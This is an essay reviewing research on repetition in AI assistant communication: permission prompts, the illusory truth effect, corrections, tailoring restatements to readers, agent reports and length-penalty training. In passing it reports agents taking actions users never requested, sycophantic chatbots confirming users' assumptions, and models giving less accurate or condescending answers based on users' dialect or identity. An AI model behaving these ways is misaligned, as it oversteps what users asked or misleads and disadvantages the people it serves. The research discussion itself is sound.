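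| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice scenario, the last version said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but after adjustment its effect could plausibly range from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People also approved slightly fewer safe requests as the prompts became more detailed. Even with the best prompt, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

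The two most detailed prompts quoted the user's limits word for word. This is a good use of verbatim repetition, because the user set the limits many steps earlier and needs to remember them to judge the action. Hossain and colleagues also took the facts from a separate record of what the agent had done. Otherwise, an agent that had misunderstood its task or followed malicious instructions could make its action sound harmless.

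### People who approve without reading

Even a well-written confirmation doesn't help if the user doesn't read it. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), only 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of the prompts.

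Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a session in which one prompt contained a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like habituation.

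An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default for many users instead of asking about each action. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason than real users to be careful. Still, the gap is so large that asking a person is clearly a poor defence against a dangerous command that appears among dozens of routine ones.

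Users are far more critical of plans than of permission prompts. They reject 39% of plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before starting. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but they also come up less often and restate the whole task as Claude understood it, so users can compare the plan with what they wanted.

Asking less often isn't enough by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants approved every action individually. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

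The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people who used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions. The participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

Repeating the original request might help when an assistant asks permission to do something the user didn't request, if the prompt contrasts the request with the action: "You asked me to book a hotel. You didn't ask me to email your manager about it. Send the email?" Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend distinguishing what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Nobody seems to have tested this wording.

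### How often an agent should check

Users waste time if they check every step, but if they check only at the end, they may have to redo everything. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model to choose points in between. In their experiment with 48 people, these intermediate checks reduced the time to finish a task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

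A simplified calculation shows what the best interval depends on. Suppose a check takes *c* seconds, redoing a step takes *r* seconds, and each step has a small probability *e* of going wrong. If the user checks every *n* steps, an error wastes about *n*/2 steps on average, so the cost per step is

*c*/*n* + *e* × *r* × *n*/2

which is lowest when *n* = √(2*c*/(*er*)). With a 10-second check, 20 seconds to redo a step and a 5% error rate, the user should check about every four or five steps. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, she should check about every 22. The agents that Zhou and colleagues had in mind failed most long tasks, so current ones should need to stop much less often.

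This treats every mistake as lost time, which is wrong for a payment she can't cancel or photos with no backup. Even a reliable agent should ask right before actions like these, and she is more likely to think about her answer if it hasn't already asked about every folder it opened. If the agent can make an action reversible, it may not need to ask. For example, it could move the 412 photos to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, then tell her what it moved and how to get it back.

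## Can repetition make a false claim more believable?

Repeating a false claim can make people more likely to believe it, even though repeating a request can expose a mistake. People tend to rate statements they have seen or heard before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

### Why repeated statements seem truer

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had college students rate their confidence in the truth of 60 claims at each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The researchers chose plausible but obscure claims, such as the true claim that lithium is the lightest metal and the false claim that the capybara, a rodent, is the largest marsupial. Some statements came up in every session and others only once. Students became more confident in the repeated statements, whether true or false, but not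 in the others.

The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth, much as students who reread a passage take ease as a sign of learning. This explanation may be incomplete, because according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, making statements easier to process in other ways, such as changing their visual contrast, has had mixed results. Another theory is that reading "the capybara is a marsupial" strengthens the link between "capybara" and "marsupial" in memory, so they seem to belong together the next time.

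*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means a repeated statement would seem truer than an equally plausible new one about 60% of the time, instead of 50%. The paper updated a 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne and colleagues, which found that ratings rose by 0.39 standard deviations when people saw the same statement again, and that repeated statements scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than new ones.

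Rewording a claim doesn't seem to stop repetition from making it more believable. The average effect was 0.36 for verbatim repetition and 0.63 for restatement, although only 16 of the 366 results involved restatement and the difference could be due to chance. The effect can also last at least a month. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people and found the effect whether the second session came immediately or a day, a week or a month later.

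### How much each exposure adds

Most experiments repeat a statement only once or twice. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia up to 27 times in one session, for four seconds each time, and asked how interesting it was. A week later, people rated the same statements and some new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful):

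| Times seen a week earlier | Average rating, first experiment | Average rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | Not tested |
| 5 | 4.49 | Not tested |
| 7 | 4.49 | Not tested |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | Not tested | 4.72 |
| 27 | Not tested | 4.87 |

A single exposure produced about half of the total increase in both experiments, and later ones added less and less. The average was 0.24 points higher after three exposures than after one, but this difference could be due to chance because the experiments had only 51 and 57 participants. Hassan and Barber used only true statements because they didn't want to leave people with false beliefs, and because earlier studies had found that repetition increases belief in unfamiliar truths and falsehoods about equally.

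What people do when they first see a statement matters more than most other features of these experiments. Ye and colleagues put the effect at 0.47 when people read passively and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statements were. The effect fell to 0.10 when people had to judge whether each statement was true, but this protection seems to fade after about two days. Someone who wants a true answer from an AI assistant may not stop to judge whether each sentence is true.

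### How much knowledge protects people

In 2015, Fazio and colleagues tested whether knowing the right answer protects people from the effect. Half of their statements concerned facts that participants knew. Repetition still made falsehoods more believable, including ones as easy to reject as "The fastest land animal is the leopard."

They compared two accounts of how this might happen. Let *K* be the chance that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* the chance that she accepts a statement because it feels familiar, and *G* the chance that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. If she checks her knowledge first, the probability that she accepts a false statement is

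(1 − *K*)[*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*].

If the feeling of familiarity comes first, it is

*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*.

Suppose she retrieves the fact about cheetahs 90% of the time and otherwise guesses "true" half the time. Before any repetition, with *F* at 0, both formulas give a 5% chance that she accepts the claim about leopards. If repetition raises *F* to 0.1, the chance becomes 5.5% when knowledge comes first and 14.5% when familiarity comes first.

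Fazio and colleagues' results fitted the second account better than the knowledge-first account. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this, partly because Fazio and colleagues' version of the knowledge-first account assumed that recognising a falsehood is as easy as recognising a truth. After revising that version, the 2025 researchers found that the two accounts explained the earlier data about equally well. They then tested 198 people on statements that included obvious falsehoods. Repetition raised acceptance by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for obvious ones, and the knowledge-first account fitted much better. So knowledge seems to protect people more than Fazio and colleagues thought, but not completely.

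The dispute matters less for someone who asks an assistant because she doesn't know the answer. If she knows nothing about the subject, *K* is 0 and the two formulas are identical.

### Should a correction repeat the false claim?

It's hard to correct a claim without mentioning it, which exposes the reader to it again. Researchers worried that people might later remember the claim but forget that it was false, and so end up believing it more than if nobody had corrected it. They called this the familiarity backfire effect.

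*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces much of the concern about repeating myths to an unpublished study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. People read a flyer that listed myths about the flu vaccine alongside the facts. Half an hour later, they misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts, and the flyer appeared to make their attitudes to the vaccine more negative. Experts then advised teachers and journalists to repeat myths as little as possible, although this study was the only clear demonstration of the effect.

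Later experiments mostly failed to find this backfire effect. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* revisited a 2017 study in which three ways of debunking vaccine myths had failed, and did not reproduce the backfire. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested corrections that were a reader's first exposure to the claim, where the risk should be greater. These corrections generally didn't backfire, even after a week. In a third experiment, which used corrections that readers had reason to distrust, people's ratings showed no backfire but their written answers did.

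Mentioning the false claim can help a correction. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* reports that people updated their beliefs more, and remembered corrections better, when researchers reminded them of the original misinformation.

The correction has to be clear, though. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, repeated statements that came with some sign that they were false were slightly less believable than new ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Telling people afterwards that a statement was false worked best, with an average effect of −1.12, while attaching a label made no reliable difference. These two estimates come from only seven and five results. General warnings that some statements might be false didn't reliably reduce the effect of repetition either, which is another reason to doubt that a permanent notice saying "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does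 much.

Suppose an assistant has wrongly told the woman with the antibiotic that she can take it with milk. If the assistant later says only "Take the capsule with water," she may think that either drink is fine. A safer correction would be "I was wrong to say you could take the capsule with milk. Milk can stop your body absorbing this antibiotic, so take it with water." This repeats the error once so that she can tell which advice to drop.

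An assistant that has to mention a claim it hasn't checked could phrase the claim as a question. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found that repetition had a substantially smaller effect on belief when claims were phrased as questions. If a paragraph explains why not to take a medicine with milk, the heading "Can you take it with milk?" should therefore be less likely to mislead readers than "Taking it with milk".

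None of this is a reason to bring up myths that nobody has mentioned. A person who asks how long to boil potatoes doesn't need to hear that salt won't make the water boil faster.

### An error stated three times in one answer

Suppose the assistant's original answer said three times that milk was fine: in the opening, in a paragraph about meals, and in the closing summary. The woman would have no more evidence for the claim after reading it the third time than after the first.

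Agreement among three independent sources is stronger evidence than one source repeating a claim three times. Suppose "milk is fine" and "milk is not fine" seem equally likely at first, and each source is right 90% of the time. If three independent sources agree, the odds that they are right are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If one source makes the claim three times, the odds are still 9 to 1.

An assistant's repeats are far from independent, because each sentence the model writes is influenced by its earlier ones. Something similar may happen over longer conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), an analysis of chats in which users developed delusional beliefs, found that users had a strong but short-lived influence on the chatbot, and that the delusions persisted mainly through the chatbot's influence on itself.

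*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* argues that it is sensible to believe repeated statements more when a source is usually right but sometimes makes errors, presumably because a random error is unlikely to recur. In an experiment with 4,947 people, repetition increased belief substantially less when most of the statements were false. If this applies to assistants, the more reliable they become, the more repetition could increase belief in their remaining errors. Readers would be wrong to treat the repetition as evidence, because an assistant that makes an error in its opening is quite likely to copy it into the summary.

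Repetition can also make readers suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition seemed to increase belief in the claim, but it also made people think the speaker was trying to persuade them, which reduced their trust and offset some of the increase. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) suggests that repetition can instead make a source more credible. Users accustomed to closing summaries may not find them suspicious.

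The two extra statements would probably raise the woman's belief only a little. In Hassan and Barber's study, two extra exposures raised participants' truth ratings by about a quarter of a point, and those exposures were spread over a session of nearly an hour. Preliminary results from Barber's laboratory suggest that spacing repeats out strengthens the effect, so repeats within a single answer may have a smaller effect.

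A bigger problem may be that repeating a false claim helps it reach readers who would otherwise have missed it, just as putting a warning in two places helps more readers see it. Some models also become wordier when they are uncertain, so they may repeat a claim more when it is less reliable.

### Tests with AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people are more likely to believe an assistant's error when the answer states it three times instead of once.

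The closest test is *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,200 people that used social media posts from two disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 US election and one about the origins of COVID-19. Some people saw identical copies of a message, some saw ChatGPT paraphrases of it, and a control group saw other posts. The paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 points on a six-point scale, but the true effect could plausibly be zero. They did make people think that more of the public agreed with the campaign's message, but this effect was not reliably larger than that of identical copies.

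Participants mostly disbelieved these claims from the start, and many would have had political reasons to keep disbelieving them. Advice about milk and antibiotics is more like obscure trivia, where repetition works best. The posts could also seem to express the views of many different people, whereas an assistant's opening and summary obviously come from the same source.

Other recent studies show that assistants can mislead people, though they don't isolate the effect of repetition. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants persuaded people of false answers in chats that lasted just over a minute on average, and they were no more persuasive when they argued for true ones. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's default replies tended to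 confirm what people already thought, which made them more confident but brought them no closer to the rule. Repeating a user's assumption could also make her more confident in it. If she mentions that she takes her capsules with milk and the assistant begins, "Since you're taking them with milk," she may reasonably conclude that milk is fine.

Researchers have also tested whether language models are susceptible to repetition. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed four small models simulated news feeds in which one statement kept reappearing. Only Gemma 3 showed the human pattern, in which repetition specifically makes a statement seem truer. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change. These results vary too much to show how a person would respond to a repeated error.

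### Repeating a claim with its doubts

Until someone runs the missing experiment, an assistant should be more cautious about repeating claims it hasn't verified than a dose it has copied from the label. It should be especially careful with summaries, which can easily lose a qualification. "Milk is probably fine, but check the leaflet" in the body of an answer may become "Milk is fine" at the end, and someone who reads only the summary won't know there was any doubt.

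Instead of repeating the claim a third time, the assistant could use the space to help her check it: "The leaflet lists any food or drink to avoid. Does it mention milk?" This prompts her to judge whether the advice is true when she first reads it, which greatly weakened the effect of repetition on belief in Ye and colleagues' analysis. It also gives her evidence from a second source.

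## How should a model decide whether this reader needs a restatement?

An assistant that has checked a claim still has to decide whether to state it once or twice. It can use a simple rule that compares the likely benefit of restating the claim with the drawbacks. The rule is only an illustration, and all the numbers used with it are assumptions.

### A rule for restating

Let *p* be the chance that the reader missed the point or has forgotten it, and *r* the chance that restating it fixes this. *L* is the loss if the problem isn't fixed, and *C* is the time and attention the restatement takes.

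If the assistant adds nothing, the expected loss is *pL*. If it restates the point, the expected loss falls to *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, but every reader pays *C*. Restating is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

*L* and *C* need the same unit, such as seconds of the reader's time. This is easy for a trivia question, where a user who missed the answer can look again in ten seconds. It is harder for a painkiller whose label allows at most eight tablets in 24 hours. If one in 1,000 people who miss this limit comes to harm, and the harm is as bad as losing 10,000 hours, then *L* is 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds. The restatement could be "If you take two at a time, that's four doses a day at most."

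The third case is OpenAI's example of a user who asks for code right after reading how to install a Python library. If she hasn't installed it, finding this out might take her a minute.

| Case | *p* | *r* | *L* (seconds) | *p* × *r* × *L* | *C* (seconds) | Restate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose | 10% | 50% | 36,000 | 1,800 | 5 | Yes |
| Trivia answer | 5% | 80% | 10 | 0.4 | 3 | No |
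| Code, in the next message | 5% | 90% | 60 | 2.7 | 10 | No |
| Code, a week later on a new computer | 60% | 90% | 60 | 32.4 | 10 | Yes |

Rough numbers are often good enough. The benefit of restating the dose would have to be 360 times smaller than this estimate to change the answer. The code question is a closer call, and its answer depends on what the assistant knows about the user.

The dose calculation doesn't justify stating the limit ten times, even though each repeat takes only five seconds to read. After one restatement, only 5% of readers still lack the point, and another sentence probably won't help most of them. If *r* falls to 10%, a second restatement saves only 0.05 × 0.1 × 36,000 = 180 seconds.

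*C* can also be much larger than the reading time. If the extra sentence makes 1% of readers miss another equally serious warning, *C* grows by 0.01 × 36,000 = 360 seconds. The first restatement is still worth including (1,800 seconds against 365), but the second isn't (180 against 365).

### Why the reader missed the point

Rewording a sentence can raise *r* when some readers misunderstood the original. Suppose that half the readers who miss the instruction to "stay upright" skipped it, and half took "upright" to mean "on your feet". Repeating the sentence verbatim might help 60% of the first group and nobody in the second, so *r* is 30%. Rewording it as "Sit or stand, but don't lie down" might help 60% of each group, so *r* is 60%.

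The reader's reply can show whether the model should reword its answer or repeat it. If she asks, "Do I really have to be on my feet for half an hour?", the model should use the new wording. If she says "Sorry, what?" to a voice assistant, it should probably repeat the original words.

### What an assistant can observe

An assistant has several kinds of evidence about a reader's needs. Nobody seems to have tested them against one another, so this ranking is a judgement:

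| Rank | Evidence | Example | What it helps to estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit request | "Explain that more simply" | *p* and *r* | People who don't know they've misunderstood won't ask |
| 2 | Follow-up question | "So I have to stand?" | *p* and *r* | Comes only after the first answer |
| 3 | Stated purpose | "I have an exam on this" | *L* and *C* | Can change during a conversation |
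| 4 | Time since the first mention | A week | *p* | The user may have kept notes |
| 5 | Channel | Speech or text | *p* and *C* | The same for everyone using that channel |
| 6 | Writing style | Missing articles | Very little | Easy to mistake for lack of knowledge |

A request for short answers raises *C*, but it is little evidence that the user has understood. An assistant should usually respect the request, but make an exception for something like the dose limit, where *L* is so large.

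A follow-up question that reveals a misunderstanding is much stronger evidence that a user missed the point than silence is that she understood it. Suppose that 10% of readers miss a point, and that 40% of them ask a question that suggests the mistake, while 2% of the other readers ask a similar one. If a user asks such a question, the chance that she missed the point rises from 10% to 69%. If she doesn't, the chance falls only to about 6%. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a user who raises no objection has understood everything.

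### Repeated questions in real conversations

Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, studied more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health that ChatGPT and Gemini users had agreed to share. They looked for two signs of difficulty: repeated prompting, in which a user sent a request closely resembling an earlier one, and requests for clarification of an answer the user found confusing.

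The odds of a clarification request varied considerably with what users were trying to do. When users wanted to learn about a subject, the odds were 2.57 times as high in finance and 1.31 times as high in health, after adjustment for other features of the conversation. The odds were lower in both fields when users wanted to look something up. This supports giving a good deal of weight to a user's stated purpose.

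In both finance and health, each extra word in the average answer was associated with about 0.3% lower odds of repeated prompting. If that relationship stayed constant, 100 extra words would be associated with about 26% lower odds.

This doesn't show that longer answers stop users from repeating themselves. People with clear, detailed requests may receive longer answers and also have less reason to ask again. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the user's goal, the topic and the length of the prompts, but the software that labeled the goals and topics made mistakes. Some users who receive a very long answer may also give up instead of asking again.

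The way the researchers measured length could also produce some of the association. If a user repeated a request, the researchers averaged the length of only the answers before the first repeat. Otherwise, they averaged the whole conversation. If answers tend to get longer as a conversation continues, conversations without a repeat will have longer average answers even if length has no effect on whether users repeat a request.

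Repeated prompting is also an imperfect sign of confusion. Freeman and Beaver, cited by Wang and colleagues, studied nearly 3,000 exchanges with a virtual assistant and found that people sometimes restated a request even when the assistant hadn't obviously misunderstood it.

The study also didn't measure restatement, and an answer may be long because it contains more facts. In finance, longer answers were associated with fewer clarification requests when the text was sparse, meaning that it had relatively few nouns, verbs and adjectives for each function word such as "the" or "of". When the text was dense, longer answers were associated with more requests. Readers may cope well with extra explanation and badly with extra facts, but a count of word types can't distinguish explanation from facts.

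### Imperfect English and perceived identity

Suppose a user writes, "what is maximum dose of this tablet for day?" The missing words aren't evidence that she doesn't understand dosing. She could be a pharmacist who speaks English as a second language, or a native speaker typing quickly on a phone. Wang and colleagues warn against treating a prompt's readability as a measure of the user's literacy or ability.

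If the model adds basic explanations because of the pharmacist's grammar, it wastes her time and, given expertise reversal, might make the answer harder for her to use. It would also make this mistake with the same people every time. Restating things to one user in five at random would occasionally annoy everybody, but reacting to a missing "the" or "a" would mean talking down to the pharmacist in every conversation.

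When models have clues about who the user is, they can also change much more than how much they explain. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises an earlier study in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short biographies of invented users before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were less accurate when the biography described someone with weaker English or less education. They also withheld information and sounded condescending more often.

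Those models are old, but *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) found a related problem in 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers took real requests for help with writing and had a model translate the Chinese ones into English at different levels of fluency, while trying to keep the meaning the same. They rated each request from 1 to 4 on qualities such as organisation and vocabulary. Each extra point on one of these scales raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5.

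The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but they did reproduce weak vocabulary and organisation. A user who asks for help because she struggles to organise an email in English may therefore get a less organised email. Some of the difference could come from meaning lost in translation, since human raters gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving meaning. The study also used simulated mistakes instead of learners' own writing, and another model graded most of the answers.

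Dialect can also affect a model's accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and reworded them in other dialects. For Singaporean and African American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on one test and 7 to 20 on another. Part of this drop comes from how the questions were selected, because the models had already answered them all correctly and accuracy could not rise. But average accuracy also fell when the researchers counted all the questions.

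Haq and Saldías compared how two open-weight models respond to dialect and to an explicit statement of identity, using more than 24,000 one-sentence answers. Saying "I'm Black" made the models refuse more often. Writing in African American or Singaporean English reduced refusals almost to zero, but the answers on subjects such as politics and religion were more negative.

Age, religion and region can also affect a model's answers. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave different answers to different groups in every application it tested, including medical advice and eligibility for government benefits. Some of these differences may be appropriate, since the right medical advice can depend on age, but a developer can't assume they all are.

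These studies show that a model may change an answer in ways its developer didn't intend once it has a clue about the user's identity, though they measured accuracy, refusals and quality rather than how often models repeat things to particular groups. It is safer for the model to respond to what the user has misunderstood. It can also use plain words for everyone where this loses nothing, and offer to answer in another language.

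### What a user said last time

An assistant that remembers earlier chats could also use the preferences a person has expressed. Nobody seems to have tested how well these predict whether the person needs a restatement. Panigrahi and August (2026) argue in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* that people's needs depend on the moment as well as on lasting traits. Even a professor may sometimes want a simple definition of a term from her own field.

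If a user said in March, "Skip the basics, I write Python every day," the assistant can reasonably use that for a Python question in December, but not for a tax question. It should also say what it leaves out, despite OpenAI's advice to use remembered information silently where possible. A note such as "I've skipped the installation" lets the user correct an outdated assumption.

### Whether models can match the reader's level

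Even a model that knows who is reading may explain things at the wrong level. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-Why*, asked GPT-4 to answer questions such as "Why do leaves change colour in the fall?" for adults with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. People who read the explanations without knowing the intended audience identified it correctly only 50% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. They mostly thought the explanations were for high-school graduates.

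For comparison, the researchers chose explanations from the web for 40 of the questions, and readers matched 79% of these to the right level. In a second experiment, people judged GPT-4's explanations about 20% less suited to their own needs than the ones from the web.

Panigrahi and August tested newer models from 2025 by asking for five versions of each answer, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. As a rough measure of jargon, they used the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, increased the jargon at every step up in expertise for only 46% of the questions, and the number of facts for 33%.

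This is a strict test, because a postdoctoral researcher and a senior one may need almost the same answer. But the results were similar when the researchers used a wider range of readers, from a child to an expert. The models were much better at increasing length, and DeepSeek-V3.1 made each version longer than the last for 99% of the questions. A model asked for a more advanced answer may therefore just write more. *On Evaluating and Improving LLM-generated Scientific Concept Explanations* (2025) found that models adapted explanations of well-being concepts to their audience but struggled to write good ones for specialists.

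These results matter for the decision rule because a restatement at the wrong level lowers *r*. If a restatement works 60% of the time at the right level and 20% at the wrong level, a model that finds the right level half the time has an *r* of 40%. Current models may do better than these results suggest, but a developer would need to test that.

### Acting without knowing the reader

When the assistant can't tell what a user needs, it can ask, offer more help, or include an optional explanation for the user to open. Suppose users ask why their bond funds fell when interest rates rose. The assistant explains that existing bonds lose value when new ones pay more, and it could add a worked example that takes 20 seconds to read.

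Half the users are beginners, and half of those don't follow the first explanation. The rest know the subject, and only 2% of them are lost. On average, *p* is 26%. The example helps 70% of the people who are lost and saves each of them two minutes. The other options need further assumptions:

| What the assistant does | Further assumptions | Average time saved per user |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the example out | None | 0 seconds |
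| Includes it for everyone | None | 1.8 seconds |
| Asks first whether the user is a beginner, and includes it if so | The question costs everyone 15 seconds, and all users answer correctly | −4 seconds |
| Ends by offering the example | The offer takes 2 seconds to read, 60% of lost users accept, and replying takes them 10 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| Puts the example behind a link | As for the offer, but with no reply to write | 8 seconds |

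The link does best here because experts can ignore it, but it only works if people who need the example realise that they do. If fewer than about 23% of lost users opened the link, including the example for everyone would be better.

Optional detail is therefore a poor place for the dose limit. Someone who thinks she may take two tablets every two hours has no reason to open a link called "More about the limit." If one in five readers who missed the limit opened the link, the benefit would fall from 1,800 seconds to 360. An assistant can give a short, expandable answer, but the short version has to include whatever the reader needs to stay safe.

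Some users like to control how complex a chatbot's answers are. Panigrahi and August had 16 people, mostly academics with a background in science or technology, explore unfamiliar topics with an ordinary chatbot and with one that had a slider for complexity. Thirteen valued the slider's flexibility. Seven typed the level they wanted into follow-up messages, including four who hadn't yet seen the slider.

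The slider had five settings, and ten people thought the settings should differ more. It also highlighted sentences that had changed substantially since the last version. The highlighting could lower *C* for a restatement, because the reader can immediately see what is new.

Asking is better when the user knows something that determines the answer. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes instructions for developers whose applications may receive questions about children's medicines. If a parent gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude asks for both, and it takes the dose from the product's label instead of its own memory. The parent can answer in a few seconds, and restatement could not supply the missing facts.

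If someone may have misread the dose limit, the assistant could ask when she plans to take her next two tablets. A teach-back question like this reveals more than "Do you understand?"

### Reports after long tasks

An agent that has worked for hours should usually restate the background, because the user saw little or none of the work. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent one evening to find out why her checkout page is slow. The next morning she reads: "H2 ruled out, N+1 confirmed, patched on b7. Merge?" The agent used these terms all night, but she has never seen them.

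A better report would be: "On a test copy of your site, the checkout page now loads in one second instead of six. It was slow because it looked up each item in the basket separately. Shall I make the same change on the live site?"

The second report takes longer to read, but *p* is close to 100%, since she can't remember explanations she never saw. With only the first report, she would also have to decide whether to change a live site without knowing what the change was. Most of the second report is new to her, even though the agent has already written it many times in its own notes.

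Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests instructing an agent to start its final message with the outcome, then set out the one or two things it needs from the user, "each explained as if new". The agent should leave out abbreviations and labels it invented while working, and choose clarity over brevity when it can't have both.

In the same guide, Anthropic also suggests telling the model not to work out facts again once the conversation has established them. This is compatible with the earlier instruction, because this one is about what the user already knows and the earlier one is about what only the agent has seen. The guide also recommends keeping reports short by leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, which is better than compressing everything into shorthand.

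Developers still need this advice with newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the model's last message may cover only the final step of a task. It suggests asking for a short recap of what the model found, what it did and what comes next, written so that someone who reads nothing else can understand it. *Prompting best practices* says that Anthropic's latest models may skip detailed summaries unless a developer asks for them.

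Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the guide to the company's current top model, also has advice on making final reports easy to follow. It says the setting for how hard the model works barely changes the length of its replies, so developers need to control length through their instructions.

An agent can also be wrong about what the user has seen. In the Fable 5.1 guide, Anthropic instructs developers to tell the model if their product hides command output. Otherwise, the model may run a command to "show" the user a result that never appears on her screen, then leave that result out of its report on the assumption that she has already read it.

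## How could a model be trained to make that decision well?

Developers can train a model to judge when to restate something, instead of relying on instructions like Anthropic's. Penalising long answers, the obvious method, discourages useful repetition as well as needless repetition.

### What a length penalty removes

With a plain length penalty, the reward for an answer during training is

reward = quality − *α* × length

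where quality is the reward model's score and *α* is a constant the developer chooses. Suppose two answers each end with a 14-word restatement. The answer about the painkiller ends, "If you take two at a time, that's four doses a day at most." An answer about planets ends, "In short, Jupiter is the largest planet in our solar system, as explained above."

The first sentence could prevent an overdose and the second is padding. But the judges whose choices trained the reward model may have understood both answers without them, and slightly preferred the longer version each time. Suppose the reward model therefore adds 0.10 for either sentence:

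| *α* per word | Effect of the dose reminder | Effect of the Jupiter summary | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 − 0.07 = +0.03 | 0.10 − 0.07 = +0.03 | Keep both |
| 0.01 | 0.10 − 0.14 = −0.04 | 0.10 − 0.14 = −0.04 | Drop both |

No value of *α* keeps the reminder and drops the summary, because the two sentences have the same score and the same length. If the reward model gave the reminder a higher score, a small penalty could remove only the summary.

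A length penalty can also change more than length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with penalties of different strengths. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got more open trivia questions wrong. Its multiple-choice scores didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. The same training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged.

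One possible reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, such as "probably" or "check the leaflet". Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases like this one, and found that none reported enough evidence that it had removed the bias without creating another. They recommend checking confidence and flattery as well as length, using answers that the newly trained model writes.

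### Separating length from quality

In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues tried to fix the quality score itself by building a reward model that gives each answer two scores. The sum of the scores has to predict which answer people preferred, but training pushes one score to correlate with length and the other not to. The developer then discards the length score and trains the assistant on the other.

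This reduced a rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When people preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, but the reward model still got most of those cases wrong.

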